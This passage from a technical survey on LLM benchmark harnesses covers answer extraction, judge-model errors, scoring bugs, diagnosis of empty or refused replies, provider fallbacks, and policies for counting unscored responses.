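To measure how often extraction goes wrong, Molfese and colleagues ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that experts had rechecked. Four people then read 1,000 replies between them and recorded which option the model had chosen, or that it had given no valid answer. The table shows how closely each extraction method matched their labels in four prompt styles, corrected for chance, with 100 as perfect agreement.

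| Method | Question only | Step-by-step reasoning | Prescribed format | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Probabilities of the letters | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Readers with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

xFinder is a language model that its developers trained to extract answers. It is hardly better than the patterns when the prompt prescribes a format. When models reason step by step, both methods get much worse, although people can still tell what the model meant.

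Prescribing an answer format can itself lower a model's score, because a model that has to reply with "Answer:" and a letter cannot work through the problem first. On science and mathematics questions, the models scored 2.5 points lower with the prescribed format than with the question alone. The difference across all subjects was 1.7 points, and prompt style mattered little in the humanities. Molfese and colleagues suspect that the real loss in science is larger, because xFinder still misreads some free replies. But some of those misreadings give points to replies that contain no valid answer, so the real loss may not be larger. The models were small, and a limit of 512 tokens per reply may have cut some of the reasoning short.

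### Answers that differ only in form

A common compromise is to let the model reason freely and prescribe the format of only the last line. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 36 open models and 15 benchmarks by asking for a last line that began with "Final answer:". A large model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, labelled every reply as correct or incorrect. Eleven people checked a random sample, and 97.5% of their 3,212 labels matched Nemotron's.

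How often the models ignored the format depended on the model and the task. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, the harness failed to find the final answer in over 60% of replies from Llama-3 70B and about 20% of those from Qwen-3 32B. On multiple-choice questions and questions about a given passage, the failure rate was often close to zero for medium-sized and large models.

A harness can find the correct answer in a response and still score it as wrong. If the reference is "$5" and the model writes "5 dollars", a character-by-character comparison fails. Harnesses therefore normalize both answers first, for instance by removing currency signs, units and thousands separators, and then compare 5 with 5. But a rule that removes all units would also accept "5 cents" for "$5". For mathematics, a program such as Math-Verify parses both expressions and tests whether they are equal,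 so 1/2 matches 0.5.

For answers in words, testers often use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris". The answer contains the whole reference, so recall is 1, but only one of its nine words belongs to the reference, so precision is 1/9. The usual combination of the two is

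2 × (1/9 × 1) / (1/9 + 1) = 0.2,

and with a pass mark of 0.5 the correct answer fails.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues split the resulting error in each model's score into a part from missing answers and a part from faulty comparisons. The table gives five cases, in percentage points relative to Nemotron's labels:

| Model and task | No answer found | Faulty comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
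| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | −30.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, mathematics | −2.6 | −7.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B, questions about a passage | 0.0 | −28.7 | −28.7 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

An unreadable reply lowers a model's score only if its answer was right, so Llama-3 70B lost only about 29 points even though over 60% of its replies were unreadable. Qwen-3 32B almost always kept to the format on multiple-choice questions but still lost 23.8 points, presumably because it wrote more than the bare letter after "Final answer:". It fell by almost 18 places among the 36 models, while Gemma-3 4B, an eighth of its size, rose by six. The large loss on passages comes mainly from wordy answers and how ROUGE-L scores them, so a harness with a more lenient rule would show a smaller loss.

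### Decimal commas and a language gap

A harness that expects English number formats can make a model look worse at mathematics in French. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models on MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. They extracted the answers with code from the data-science website Kaggle, and GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Other models showed similar gaps, which would usually suggest that they reason less well outside English.

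The Kaggle code looks for the word for "Answer" in the language of the question, deletes all commas after it and keeps the last number. It treats a dot as a decimal point and removes trailing zeros after it. The code therefore reads "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2, and "18,00", meaning 18 euros, as 1800. Adapting the code to French number formats raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points. Gemma 3 27B scored only 45.2% in Bengali, mainly because it wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the code did not convert.

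Translation errors caused much of the remaining gap. In one problem, every second glass costs 60% of the normal price of $5. The German version applies the discount to every glass after the first, so four glasses cost $14 instead of $16, and a model that understands the German correctly is marked wrong. Correcting the questions raised GPT-5's French score by another 8.4 points. Its English score also rose by 2.0 points, because some of the English originals were faulty or ambiguous. In total, the gap between the two languages fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

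Peter and colleagues' correction method may exaggerate how completely the gap disappeared. They looked for errors in questions that most strong models had failed, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate those questions again, and repeated the translation or reworded the question until models could solve it. This procedure misses errors that don't lower scores, such as "Thursday" for "Tuesday" in a German question that most models still answered correctly. It may also have made some hard questions easier. The 10 points from number formats do not depend on this selection. Some smaller models still show a real language gap. On the corrected test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

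### Judge models and their mistakes

A judge model can recognize "5 dollars" as "$5" without a separate rule for every unit. The harness sends the judge the question, the reference answer and the reply, and asks for a verdict in a fixed form, such as "True" or "False". Replacing patterns with a judge can make the scores more accurate, but a weak judge can make them less accurate. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the pattern and Math-Verify agreed with Nemotron's labels on 73.3% of replies, while Qwen-3 14B agreed on 93.6%. The smallest Qwen-3 model agreed on 58.7%, and the largest version of JudgeLM, a family of models built for grading, agreed on 45.5%.

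Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less computation, a 210-million-parameter classifier that they trained on about a million labelled replies. It agreed with the labels on 93.7% of the MATH replies. However, Nemotron produced the labels for both training and testing, so any of its mistakes that the classifier learned would count as agreement.

A model that extracts or grades answers may solve the question itself. To test this, Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder ambiguous replies that did not settle on any option. On ARC, the set of science questions, the larger xFinder model still returned an option for up to 67.6% of them, and 82.3% of these options were correct. The model under test would then have received points for answers that xFinder supplied. xFinder also overlooked contradictions. Of 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one option but whose conclusion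 named another, it marked only 1.9% as having no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues constructed these replies to be difficult, so the percentages do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary tests.

A judge that was good enough to grade older models can also be too weak to grade newer ones. Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad problems with its own judge model, Omni-Judge. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), a mathematician read all the problems twice. The team edited 647 and set aside 247 that were unsuitable for grading against a fixed answer, for example because they asked for a proof. The revised set is Omni-MATH-2. Five leading models of late 2025 answered the other 4,181 problems, and both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini graded the answers.

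Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini judged the answers, but not when Omni-Judge did. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 about 3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the problems, and 7 to 12 points lower on the hardest quarter. The choice of judge therefore mattered most on the hardest problems, which are meant to distinguish the best models.

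Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed, to find out which judge was right. They excluded 14 cases with a faulty question or reference answer and found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the rest. Most often, it had misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. For example, it rejected a fraction that differed from the reference only in how far it was simplified, and the formula ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉ (rounded up to a whole number) where the reference gave an equivalent sum.

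The 96.4% is Omni-Judge's error rate on a sample of answers where the two judges disagreed. They disagreed on only 8.1% of GPT-5's answers, so if the sample is representative, Omni-Judge was wrong and GPT-5 mini right on about 7% of all GPT-5's answers. Omni-Judge's overall error rate would also include any mistakes that both judges made, which the sample could not contain. GPT-5's total score hardly depended on the judge, so Omni-Judge's false failures and false passes nearly cancelled out.

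GPT-5 mini was the better judge, but it could not make up for faulty questions and references. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs but omits (9, 2), which qualifies because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete solution, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had been instructed to treat the reference as correct. The problems that Ballon and colleagues had set aside included 61 that had an image in the original contest. For 28 of these, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to solve them. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies as wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 as wrong. Both judges also marked many good answers to estimation problems as wrong, including one that would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's rule.

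Judging is harder still when there is no short reference answer. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, labelled 12,500 code comments that models had written in five languages. Judge models agreed with these labels more closely than any other automatic method did. But their reliability varied between languages, they were too critical overall, and they missed many errors of language and meaning. Some of the other methods, which use neural networks to measure a comment's similarity to a reference, often failed to distinguish correct comments from random noise.

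### When the judge's verdict is unreadable

The harness has to extract the judge's verdict too, and this fails if the judge refuses, runs out of tokens or words its verdict in an unexpected way. Masters and colleagues' code audit found that harnesses treat such output in incompatible ways. OpenAI's Evals library assigns the lowest score on the scale. FastChat, the program behind the conversation test MT-Bench, records −1 and leaves these replies out of the average. VisualWebArena, a test of agents that use websites, drops the whole task. In OpenAI's simple-evals, the code for SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, records that the tested model did not attempt the question.

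Suppose a judge rates eight replies 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 and returns unreadable verdicts for two more. The average is 5.8 if the harness assigns the lowest score to those two and 7.0 if it leaves them out. If one model's replies lead to unreadable verdicts more often than another's, this choice can change their ranking. The published average does not show how many verdicts were unreadable, so readers cannot correct for them.

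### Scoring code that computes something else

Some errors affect every item because the code computes the wrong quantity. For example, Zhao and colleagues found an issue report with ROUGE-L scores near 1.0 on all the summarising tasks of LongBench, a test with long documents. A score of exactly 1.0 would mean that the model had reproduced the reference summaries word for word.

Other wrong results look more plausible. Hugging Face's Evaluate library contains a metric called mean_iou for programs that mark the pixels of an object in an image. Let TP be the number of pixels marked correctly, FP the number marked wrongly, and FN the number missed. Intersection over union (IoU), which the metric is named after, is

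TP / (TP + FP + FN).

The code was meant to compute intersection over union (IoU), but it left out false positives (FP) and computed TP / (TP + FN), which is recall. A program that marks 400 pixels to cover a 100-pixel object has an IoU of 0.25 but a recall of 1. The code therefore rewarded programs for marking too many pixels, and nobody noticed until a user compared its output with that of another implementation.

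A scoring rule that works on one dataset can also fail on another. BBQ tests for social bias with questions that often can't be answered from the text, so the correct answer is "unknown". EleutherAI's harness located the "unknown" answers by fixed positions in a list. When a user ran the test on a dataset with a different distribution of answers, the harness misclassified more than 8,000 of them. Running the harness on the data it was written for would not have revealed the problem.

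COMET, a program that scores translations, accepted a setting that selects one of two mathematical functions, but two of its model types ignored the setting and always used the default. Their scores therefore differed from what the documentation described, and COMET gave no error message.

### The same outputs under different rules

Comparing two harnesses usually means running the model twice, so chance and other settings also affect the result. Masters and colleagues avoided this by taking outputs that others had published and changing only the rule that turned them into a score:

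| Benchmark | What changed | Largest difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Test program or extraction rule | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | Test program or extraction rule | 1.0 |
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | Fixed rule or judge model | 4.17 |
| tau-bench (customer-service agents) | Final state of the database or the agent's tool calls | 16.9 |
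| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Better than the median entry or gold medal only | 20.9 |

The small differences on HumanEval and GPQA show that rules can agree closely, but rules that agree may share a mistake. The GPQA result also depends on the outputs. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the pattern agreed with the labels on only 68.0% of GPQA replies, which came from many small models.

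On BrowseComp, the four graders disagreed on 274 of 5,064 answers, or 5.4%. Most of these disagreements must involve grading errors, because each question has a short, fixed answer, and when two graders disagree about the same reply, one is normally wrong. In 26 of the 274 cases, a judge model failed an answer that matched the reference exactly.

The same MLE-Bench submissions have a success rate of 34.2% if success means beating the median entry, and 13.3% if it means winning a gold medal. Both figures are correct, and they mislead only if a report calls either one "the pass rate" without stating the threshold.

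Masters and colleagues conclude that the scoring rule matters more as tasks become more complex. Their results fit this, but the size of each difference also depends on which rules they compared. A gold medal is a much stricter standard than a median threshold, and comparing gold with silver would probably have produced a smaller gap. They also used only published outputs to which at least two existing rules applied, so their cases are not a random sample of benchmarks.

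When tau-bench's two scoring rules disagree, whether the disagreement is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. One rule checks whether the database ends in the right state, for example whether the customer's booking has changed as requested. The other checks whether the agent made the expected tool calls. An agent that reaches the right result by another route passes the first check and can fail the second. That failure is an error if the score is meant to measure how often customers get what they asked for, but it is correct if the test is about following a prescribed procedure. The choice of rule reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so anyone claiming that one of them is the better customer-service agent has to specify which of these abilities they mean.

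## What kinds of unexpected response occur, and how can their cause be found?

A scoring rule is written for a certain kind of reply, such as text containing a letter from A to D. An unexpected response is any other reply, or no reply at all. If the harness records a 0 for every unexpected response, an overloaded server lowers the score just as wrong answers do.

Much of the evidence about the cause of an unexpected response comes from two fields that the provider sends with the text. The status code shows whether the request succeeded (200) or failed (400 and above). The stop reason shows why the model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven stop reasons, including a natural end, the token limit, a full context window and a refusal. The table's classification is provisional, and some responses fit two rows.

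| Response | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Service error | Overload, rate limit or invalid request | Status code of 400 or more; an overload passes, while an invalid request fails every time |
| Empty reply | Reasoning that used up the token limit, a filter, a provider fault or the message history | Stop reason and token counts together |
| Cut-off reply | Token limit, full context window or stop sequence | Stop reason; output tokens equal to the limit |
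| Endless repetition | Weak model, often with randomness switched off | Raw text; a higher limit only makes it longer |
| Refusal by the model | Training or the system prompt | Words of refusal with a normal stop reason; usually recurs with another provider |
| Block by a separate safety filter | A classifier that reacted to the prompt or the reply | Special stop reason, often with zero output tokens |
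| Abstention | Missing knowledge, or a prompt that invites caution | Raw text such as "I don't know" |
| Several answers | Hedging, a change of mind or an ambiguous item | Raw text; more than one match for the extraction pattern |
| Right content in the wrong format | Poor instruction-following, an unclear prompt or a strict parser | A person can read the answer; another format works |
| Challenge to the question | A faulty item, or a model that evades a sound one | Raw text beside the original item |

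The last four kinds normally end with the same stop reason as an ordinary answer, so a person or program has to read the text to detect them. Reading the reply alone may not be enough to find the cause. For the olympiad problems with missing images, only a comparison with the original contest showed that GPT-5's objections were justified.

### Five causes of an empty reply

An empty reply shows why a symptom does not identify its cause. The raw text is the same in all five cases below.

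| Other evidence in the log | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Status code 429 or 500 | Service error that the harness stored as an empty text | Repeat the call later |
| Stop at the token limit, many reasoning tokens | Reasoning left no room for an answer | Raise the limit |
| Stop reason "refusal", zero output tokens | Safety filter | Read the category of the block |
| Normal stop, two or three output tokens | Message history that the harness built badly | Correct the history |
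| Normal stop, over a thousand output tokens | Provider fault or parsing error | Inspect the unparsed response; try another provider |

A model can use its whole token limit on reasoning, as Qwen3-8B did on GSM8K. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* advises testers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens at first, because hidden reasoning counts towards the limit. A developer on Google's forum, in *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, set a limit of 100 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and got no text back. The total was 109 tokens, including 10 in the prompt, so the model had used 99 without producing visible text.

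The stop reason there was the token limit, which made the diagnosis easy. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers found the cause from the token counts instead. Their application never received any text, and the output was always exactly 2,048 tokens. Replies that end naturally vary in length, so a constant count suggests a limit. In this case it was a default that the developers had not set.

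Token counts also help to check the other fields. Another forum thread, *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, describes a reply that broke off under a limit of 200 tokens although its status was "complete". In *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, a developer reports empty replies with a normal stop reason and about 1,500 tokens, all used for reasoning. The developer suspected that either the model had failed to add its answer or software had misread the structure of the response. Each thread is one user's account, but they are reason enough not to rely on the stop reason alone.

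The harness can also cause an empty reply. If it adds a sentence after each tool result it sends to a Claude model, the history contains user text after every tool call, and the model learns from this pattern to end its turn. Anthropic advises against resending the same request unchanged, because the model has already treated its turn as finished.

Sending the same prompt through another provider is a good test for a provider fault. Epoch AI saw one such fault, in which replies broke off before reaching the token limit. If the second provider returns a full reply, the likely cause is the first provider or the connection to it. If the problem persists, the cause could be the model or the harness, which built both requests.

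### Repetition and broken formats

A model that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit produces the same stop reason as one that needed more room for a good answer. Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models*, counted such cases. They gave seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters a set of hospital notes and asked for the medical information in JSON, XML or YAML. They measured only whether a standard program could read the output.

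In 221 cases their software found no structured record in the reply, and 218 of these replies were endless repetitions of text such as "Hepatic dysfunction". The limit on reply length was already 8,192 tokens. A more tolerant search pattern could have recovered a complete record in at most the other three cases, so reading a few raw replies would have kept a tester from repairing the search pattern when the main fault was repetition.

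Failures of this type made up 2.4% of all unreadable outputs from the 14-billion-parameter models, 21.0% from the 8-billion models and 19.0% from the smallest. The share didn't fall steadily as size increased, and only two of the models had 14 billion parameters. The prompt made a bigger difference, with a share of 2.4% when it asked for everything in the note and 45.5% when it asked for one category, such as medications. Neveditsin and colleagues always had the model pick the most probable token, which encourages loops, so a little randomness may remove some of the repetitions.

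Most of the other failures were small syntax errors. For example, a blood pressure of 128/68 written without quotation marks makes a JSON file invalid, even though a person could read it. Neveditsin and colleagues were testing whether hospital software could use the output, so invalid JSON was a failure they meant to measure. In a test of medical knowledge, the same failure would be an artefact of the test harness.

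Asking for the same content in another format helps to separate formatting errors from an inability to organise the content. With the broad prompt, Qwen3-4B produced readable JSON for 95.3% of the notes but readable YAML for only 29.0%, so its trouble with YAML is little evidence about its ability to organise a note's content. Some of the trouble came from the data. To protect patients, the notes replace names with placeholders that contain asterisks, which have a special meaning in YAML. Notes with real names would not cause that error.

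The cause of a long reply is harder to identify when the reply contains no repetition. The release notes for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the command-line tasks on which Anthropic tested memory limits, attribute most remaining errors to refusals and exceeded output limits. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its output limit. But the testers had not switched on a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens. Both the model's wordiness and the configuration could explain these errors until someone reruns the tasks with that setting on.

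### Refusals, filters and substitute models

A model refuses by writing that it will not help. A safety filter is a separate classifier that screens the prompt or the reply and can stop the process without the model writing anything. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a response blocked by its filters has status code 200, the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the filter acts before the model starts to write, the text is empty and the output token count is zero. Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates will miss these blocks because the status code signals success.

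Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses* describes two kinds of block. If a filter blocks the prompt, the response has a field with feedback on the prompt but no candidate reply. If a filter blocks the model's reply, the response has a candidate with a stop reason but no content. The stop reasons listed in Google Cloud's documentation include a term on the customer's own blocklist and text that may recite a source, so a block does not always mean that the question was dangerous.

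A harness's default settings can hide the cause of an unexpected response. *Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how the institute's harness, Inspect, handles blocks by Anthropic's filters. By default, Inspect scores a blocked task like any other, and the task typically gets zero, "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". An optional setting turns the block into an error that names the category of block.

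The timing of a refusal can show which filter caused it. The biology-software company LatchBio ran Claude Fable 5.1 on several sets of biological tasks. On biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost immediately, which suggests a filter on the input. On the other sets, most came after the model had begun its analysis, with a median of about 1,900 output tokens and four commands. Refusal rates also varied with the scaffold. On one set, SpatialBench-Verified, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a scaffold called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 instead refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on all sets outside biosecurity, so neither scaffold leads to more refusals across both models.

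Sometimes the prompt template causes the unexpected response. Anthropic's filters can block requests that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning, and Anthropic gives a "reasoning" field in JSON output as a common example. Test authors often include such a field to inspect the model's reasoning. If the field triggers the filter, the remedy is to change the template.

A block may also go unnoticed because another model answers in place of the one being tested. Testers can switch on this fallback for Anthropic's models. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two older models as substitutes, and 79.03% if every task with a substitute counts as a failure. Substitutes helped with 23 of the 267 tasks. The two scores correspond to 227 and 211 solved tasks, so 16 of the 23 were solved. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks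 in about 8% of the tasks in its index for the earlier Claude Fable 5, mostly on science questions.

The response includes the name of the model that answered, but a harness loses it if it stores only the name of the model requested. After one block, Anthropic may also send later turns of the conversation straight to the substitute. Those turns contain no marker of a handover, since no model declined them, so the change is visible only in the model name and the usage record. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting of some requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, so tests of OpenAI's models also need to check which model answered.

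### Tests in which refusing is the finding

A refusal is usually a nuisance on an arithmetic problem, but it can be the most informative reply in a test of opinions or personality. Tests that force a choice hide these refusals. For example, comparing the probabilities of the options yields a choice even when the model would have refused to answer in writing.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 414 survey questions about public issues. It compared the option whose letter had the highest probability as the first token with the option chosen in the written answer. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained a good part of the mismatch, since the smallest model refused 51.4% of the questions. That model also refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so its written answers failed on that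 subject, while the first-token probabilities still produced a score.

Adding a sample question with "Answer: C" to the template distorted the choice further, making C the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter about 85% of the time. A related paper, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that models' written answers were less sensitive to changes in the options than their most probable letters were.

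*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) compared eight ways to get a closed answer from ten open models, using 32 million simulated replies to political surveys. Methods based on token probabilities produced more invalid responses, especially with reasoning models. Restricting the model's vocabulary to the permitted options worked best overall. With models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement between different wordings and orders of the options was 0.74 for this method and 0.27 for first-token probabilities, where 1 is perfect. The software package *QSTN* (2025) supports token probabilities, restricted answers, and free answers that a model classifies afterwards.

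Ahnert and colleagues wanted to predict how people with certain characteristics had answered, which they distinguish from evaluating the model itself. Restricting a model's output to the permitted options makes refusal impossible. This is reasonable for simulating a voter whose answer is on record, but a poor choice for finding out which questions a model avoids. Adding a neutral middle option does not solve the problem. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) argues from research on human respondents that a middle option is ambiguous and differs from an option not to answer.

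Excluding refused questions also changes what the test covers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with European survey respondents and dropped from its main analysis every question that at least one model refused completely. The dropped questions included the two that respondents most often left unanswered, which were about their left-right political position and claims of sexual harassment. The remaining questions were therefore less sensitive than the original set.

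Refusal rates can depend on which group of people a question is about, as well as on what it asks. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 refused. On questions about how it would feel in a social situation, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On questions about what to do, the counts were 58 and 33. Bias audits often delete refusals before scoring, which would have removed this difference. Keeping the refusals did not help, because most scoring tools that could tell biased replies from harmless ones treated a polite refusal as harmless.

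The first search for refusals missed 20 about North Koreans because it looked for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and they had a curly one. As a result, the model appeared to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as those about Americans, instead of 1.76 times. Some replies opened with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered. Kashif and colleagues recommend a third category for these, since they were more common for Americans and counting them as either refusals or answers would have made the difference between the two groups less clear.

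One call per prompt can miss a refusal. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B answered a questionnaire as each of 627 invented people, three times per person with different random seeds. It refused at least once for 107 of them, but all three times for only 17. Refusals were more frequent for certain groups, such as teenagers and very religious people, so a single run would have given an incomplete picture of whom the test fails for.

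Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, planned for refusals from the start. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, scripted users revealed a political identity and then asked for a position on one of five topics. Timoneda counted an answer that avoided taking a position as a refusal, even if the system had not openly declined. On abortion, Claude took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. All six systems adapted to the user's view on a harmless control topic, pineapple on pizza, so inability does not explain their restraint on other topics. The experiment could not show what caused that restraint. Timoneda notes that outsiders usually cannot tell whether training, a system prompt or a filter produced such behaviour, because developers disclose only part of the process.

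### Fields to store for later diagnosis

A harness can preserve the evidence that the provider does supply. For every call, it should store:

- the exact prompt, including the system prompt and message history, and all settings;
- the complete response before any parsing, with partial text if the reply broke off;
- the status code and any error message;
- the stop reason and its details, in the provider's own terms;
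- the numbers of input, output and reasoning tokens;
- the provider, the requested model and the model that answered;
- the time, the duration and the random seed if there is one;
- every attempt, including those that a retry replaced;
- the extracted answer, the verdict and the version of the code that produced them.

The provider's original stop reason matters because harnesses translate it into their own terms. Inspect, for example, records Anthropic's "refusal" as "content_filter". Anthropic also has a separate value for replies that ended at a stop sequence, a string set by the harness to end the reply, while Google Cloud uses the same value for these and for replies that ended naturally. If a harness cut replies off at a colon, as the leaderboard's version of GSM8K did, Google's stop reason would look normal, and only the stored settings and the unfinished text would reveal the mistake.

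## How should unexpected responses be counted?

A tester who knows why a response has no score still has to choose how the harness will count it. The five common policies are to retry the request, count the response as wrong, drop it from the denominator, replace it with a random guess, and report it as a separate category.

Suppose two models answer the same 200 four-option questions. Model A gets 120 right and 60 wrong, and 20 of its responses have no score. Model B gets 122 right and 76 wrong, and 2 of its responses have no score.

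| Policy | Question about the model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | How often is it right once every item has a readable answer? | 60–70%, depending on the new replies | 61–62% |
| Count as wrong | How often does one request produce a usable right answer? | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Drop | How often is it right when it gives a readable answer? | 66.7% | 61.6% |
| Random guess | How would it score if someone filled in its blanks blindly? | 62.5% on average | 61.3% on average |
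| Separate category | How often does each outcome occur? | 60% right, 30% wrong, 10% unscored | 61% right, 38% wrong, 1% unscored |

B leads by one percentage point if unscored responses count as wrong, but A leads by five if the harness drops them. A also leads if the harness replaces them with random guesses, because with four options per question, five of A's 20 guesses will be right on average. With ten options, B would lead by 61.1% to 61.0% under the same policy.

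Counting unscored responses as wrong suits a buyer whose application sends each request once and has no use for an empty reply. If they are dropped, the score covers only the answers that a model completed, and the two models have different tests, of 180 and 198 questions. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), for example, excludes malformed replies, so its results are based on 554 clinical trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 626 for GPT 5.1.

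*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers, server errors and missing outputs as wrong. It argues that a fixed denominator keeps models comparable and stops a model from raising its score by declining hard questions. That is a good reason to count refusals, but a poor one to count server errors, which have nothing to do with medical knowledge. The rule also penalizes some sensible replies. When the testers removed the images from the questions, GPT-5-family models sometimes answered that the figure was missing and got no credit.

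One test can need two rules for counting unexpected responses. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the right option from some questions to see whether models abstain. On the original questions, it counts a completed reply without a valid label as wrong. It excludes such replies from the abstention rate and tracks them separately, because a malformed reply is neither an abstention nor a choice.

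Counting unexpected responses in a separate category preserves information that a single score hides. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), 49 of 450 Qwen replies to MATH problems ended without a final answer under a limit of 2,048 tokens, compared with 5 of 300 from DeepSeek models and none of 750 replies to ARC questions. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, DeepSeek had no missing answers. But anyone who wants to rank models still has to decide how much an unscored response should count.

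### Random guesses and nearest matches

The test harness described in *MMLU-Pro* (Yubo Wang, Xueguang Ma and colleagues, 2024) picks an option at random when it cannot read a reply. It first looks for a phrase such as "answer is (C)", then tries a second pattern for "Answer:", and guesses if both fail. Most of the questions have ten options, so about one unreadable reply in ten is marked correct. If the harness could not read 1,000 of the 12,032 replies, guessing would add about 100 correct answers, or 0.8 percentage points. The standard deviation of that bonus would be less than 0.1 percentage points, so repeating the guesses would hardly change it. The stored results would also contain 1,000 random letters that did not come from the model, which would make later error analysis harder.

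*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) describes choosing a random option as the standard fallback in multiple-choice tests when no answer can be extracted from a reply. It proposes that models write out the whole answer, which a small language model then matches to the option closest in meaning. If the extraction patterns fail, the harness uses the last sentence of the reply. This uses evidence that a random guess ignores, but it always selects the closest option, even if the reply doesn't settle on one.

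Hasan and Lwowski (2026) show in *Same Outputs, Different Scores* how much a fallback can affect scores. They examined the official scoring code of eight benchmarks for models that process images as well as text, and applied different scoring rules to the same stored replies from five open models. One of the benchmarks, MMAD, includes questions about whether an industrial part is defective. If its code finds no answer letter in a reply, it selects the option with the most similar spelling, however slight the similarity. When a model replied "The object is a nail", the code chose "Yes" and awarded the point.

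On 1,670 MMAD questions, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% when unreadable replies were assigned to the nearest matching option and 44.4% when they were counted as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2%. The other three models always gave a clear letter, so the rule did not affect their scores. Nearest matching added 21 points to Pixtral's score, whereas a coin toss would have added about 15, because matching tends to select the option that is more often right.

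Human readers then judged 110 of the unreadable replies without seeing the reference answers. The models had chosen an option in only 23% of these replies, but the nearest-match rule marked 72% of all 110 as correct. Counting all the replies as wrong was also inaccurate, because 17% gave the right answer in words, such as "No." Nearest matching can also lower a score, as it did on the medical benchmark PMC-VQA, where the official code took 19 points off Llama's score, mostly by replacing answers that it had already read correctly.

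Varying only the fallback did not robustly change the ranking of the five small models. Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing the share of replies that trigger the fallback, along with the score under at least two rules. Sometimes, though, the tester should repair the extraction pattern before choosing a fallback. The official pattern for ScienceQA accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Accepting both forms, and counting the remaining unreadable replies as wrong, raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 74.3%.

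### Why unscored replies are rarely missing at random

Statisticians face the same problem when people leave parts of a survey blank. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes the gaps. His theory distinguishes three kinds of missing data. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook section, illustrates them with a weighing scale.

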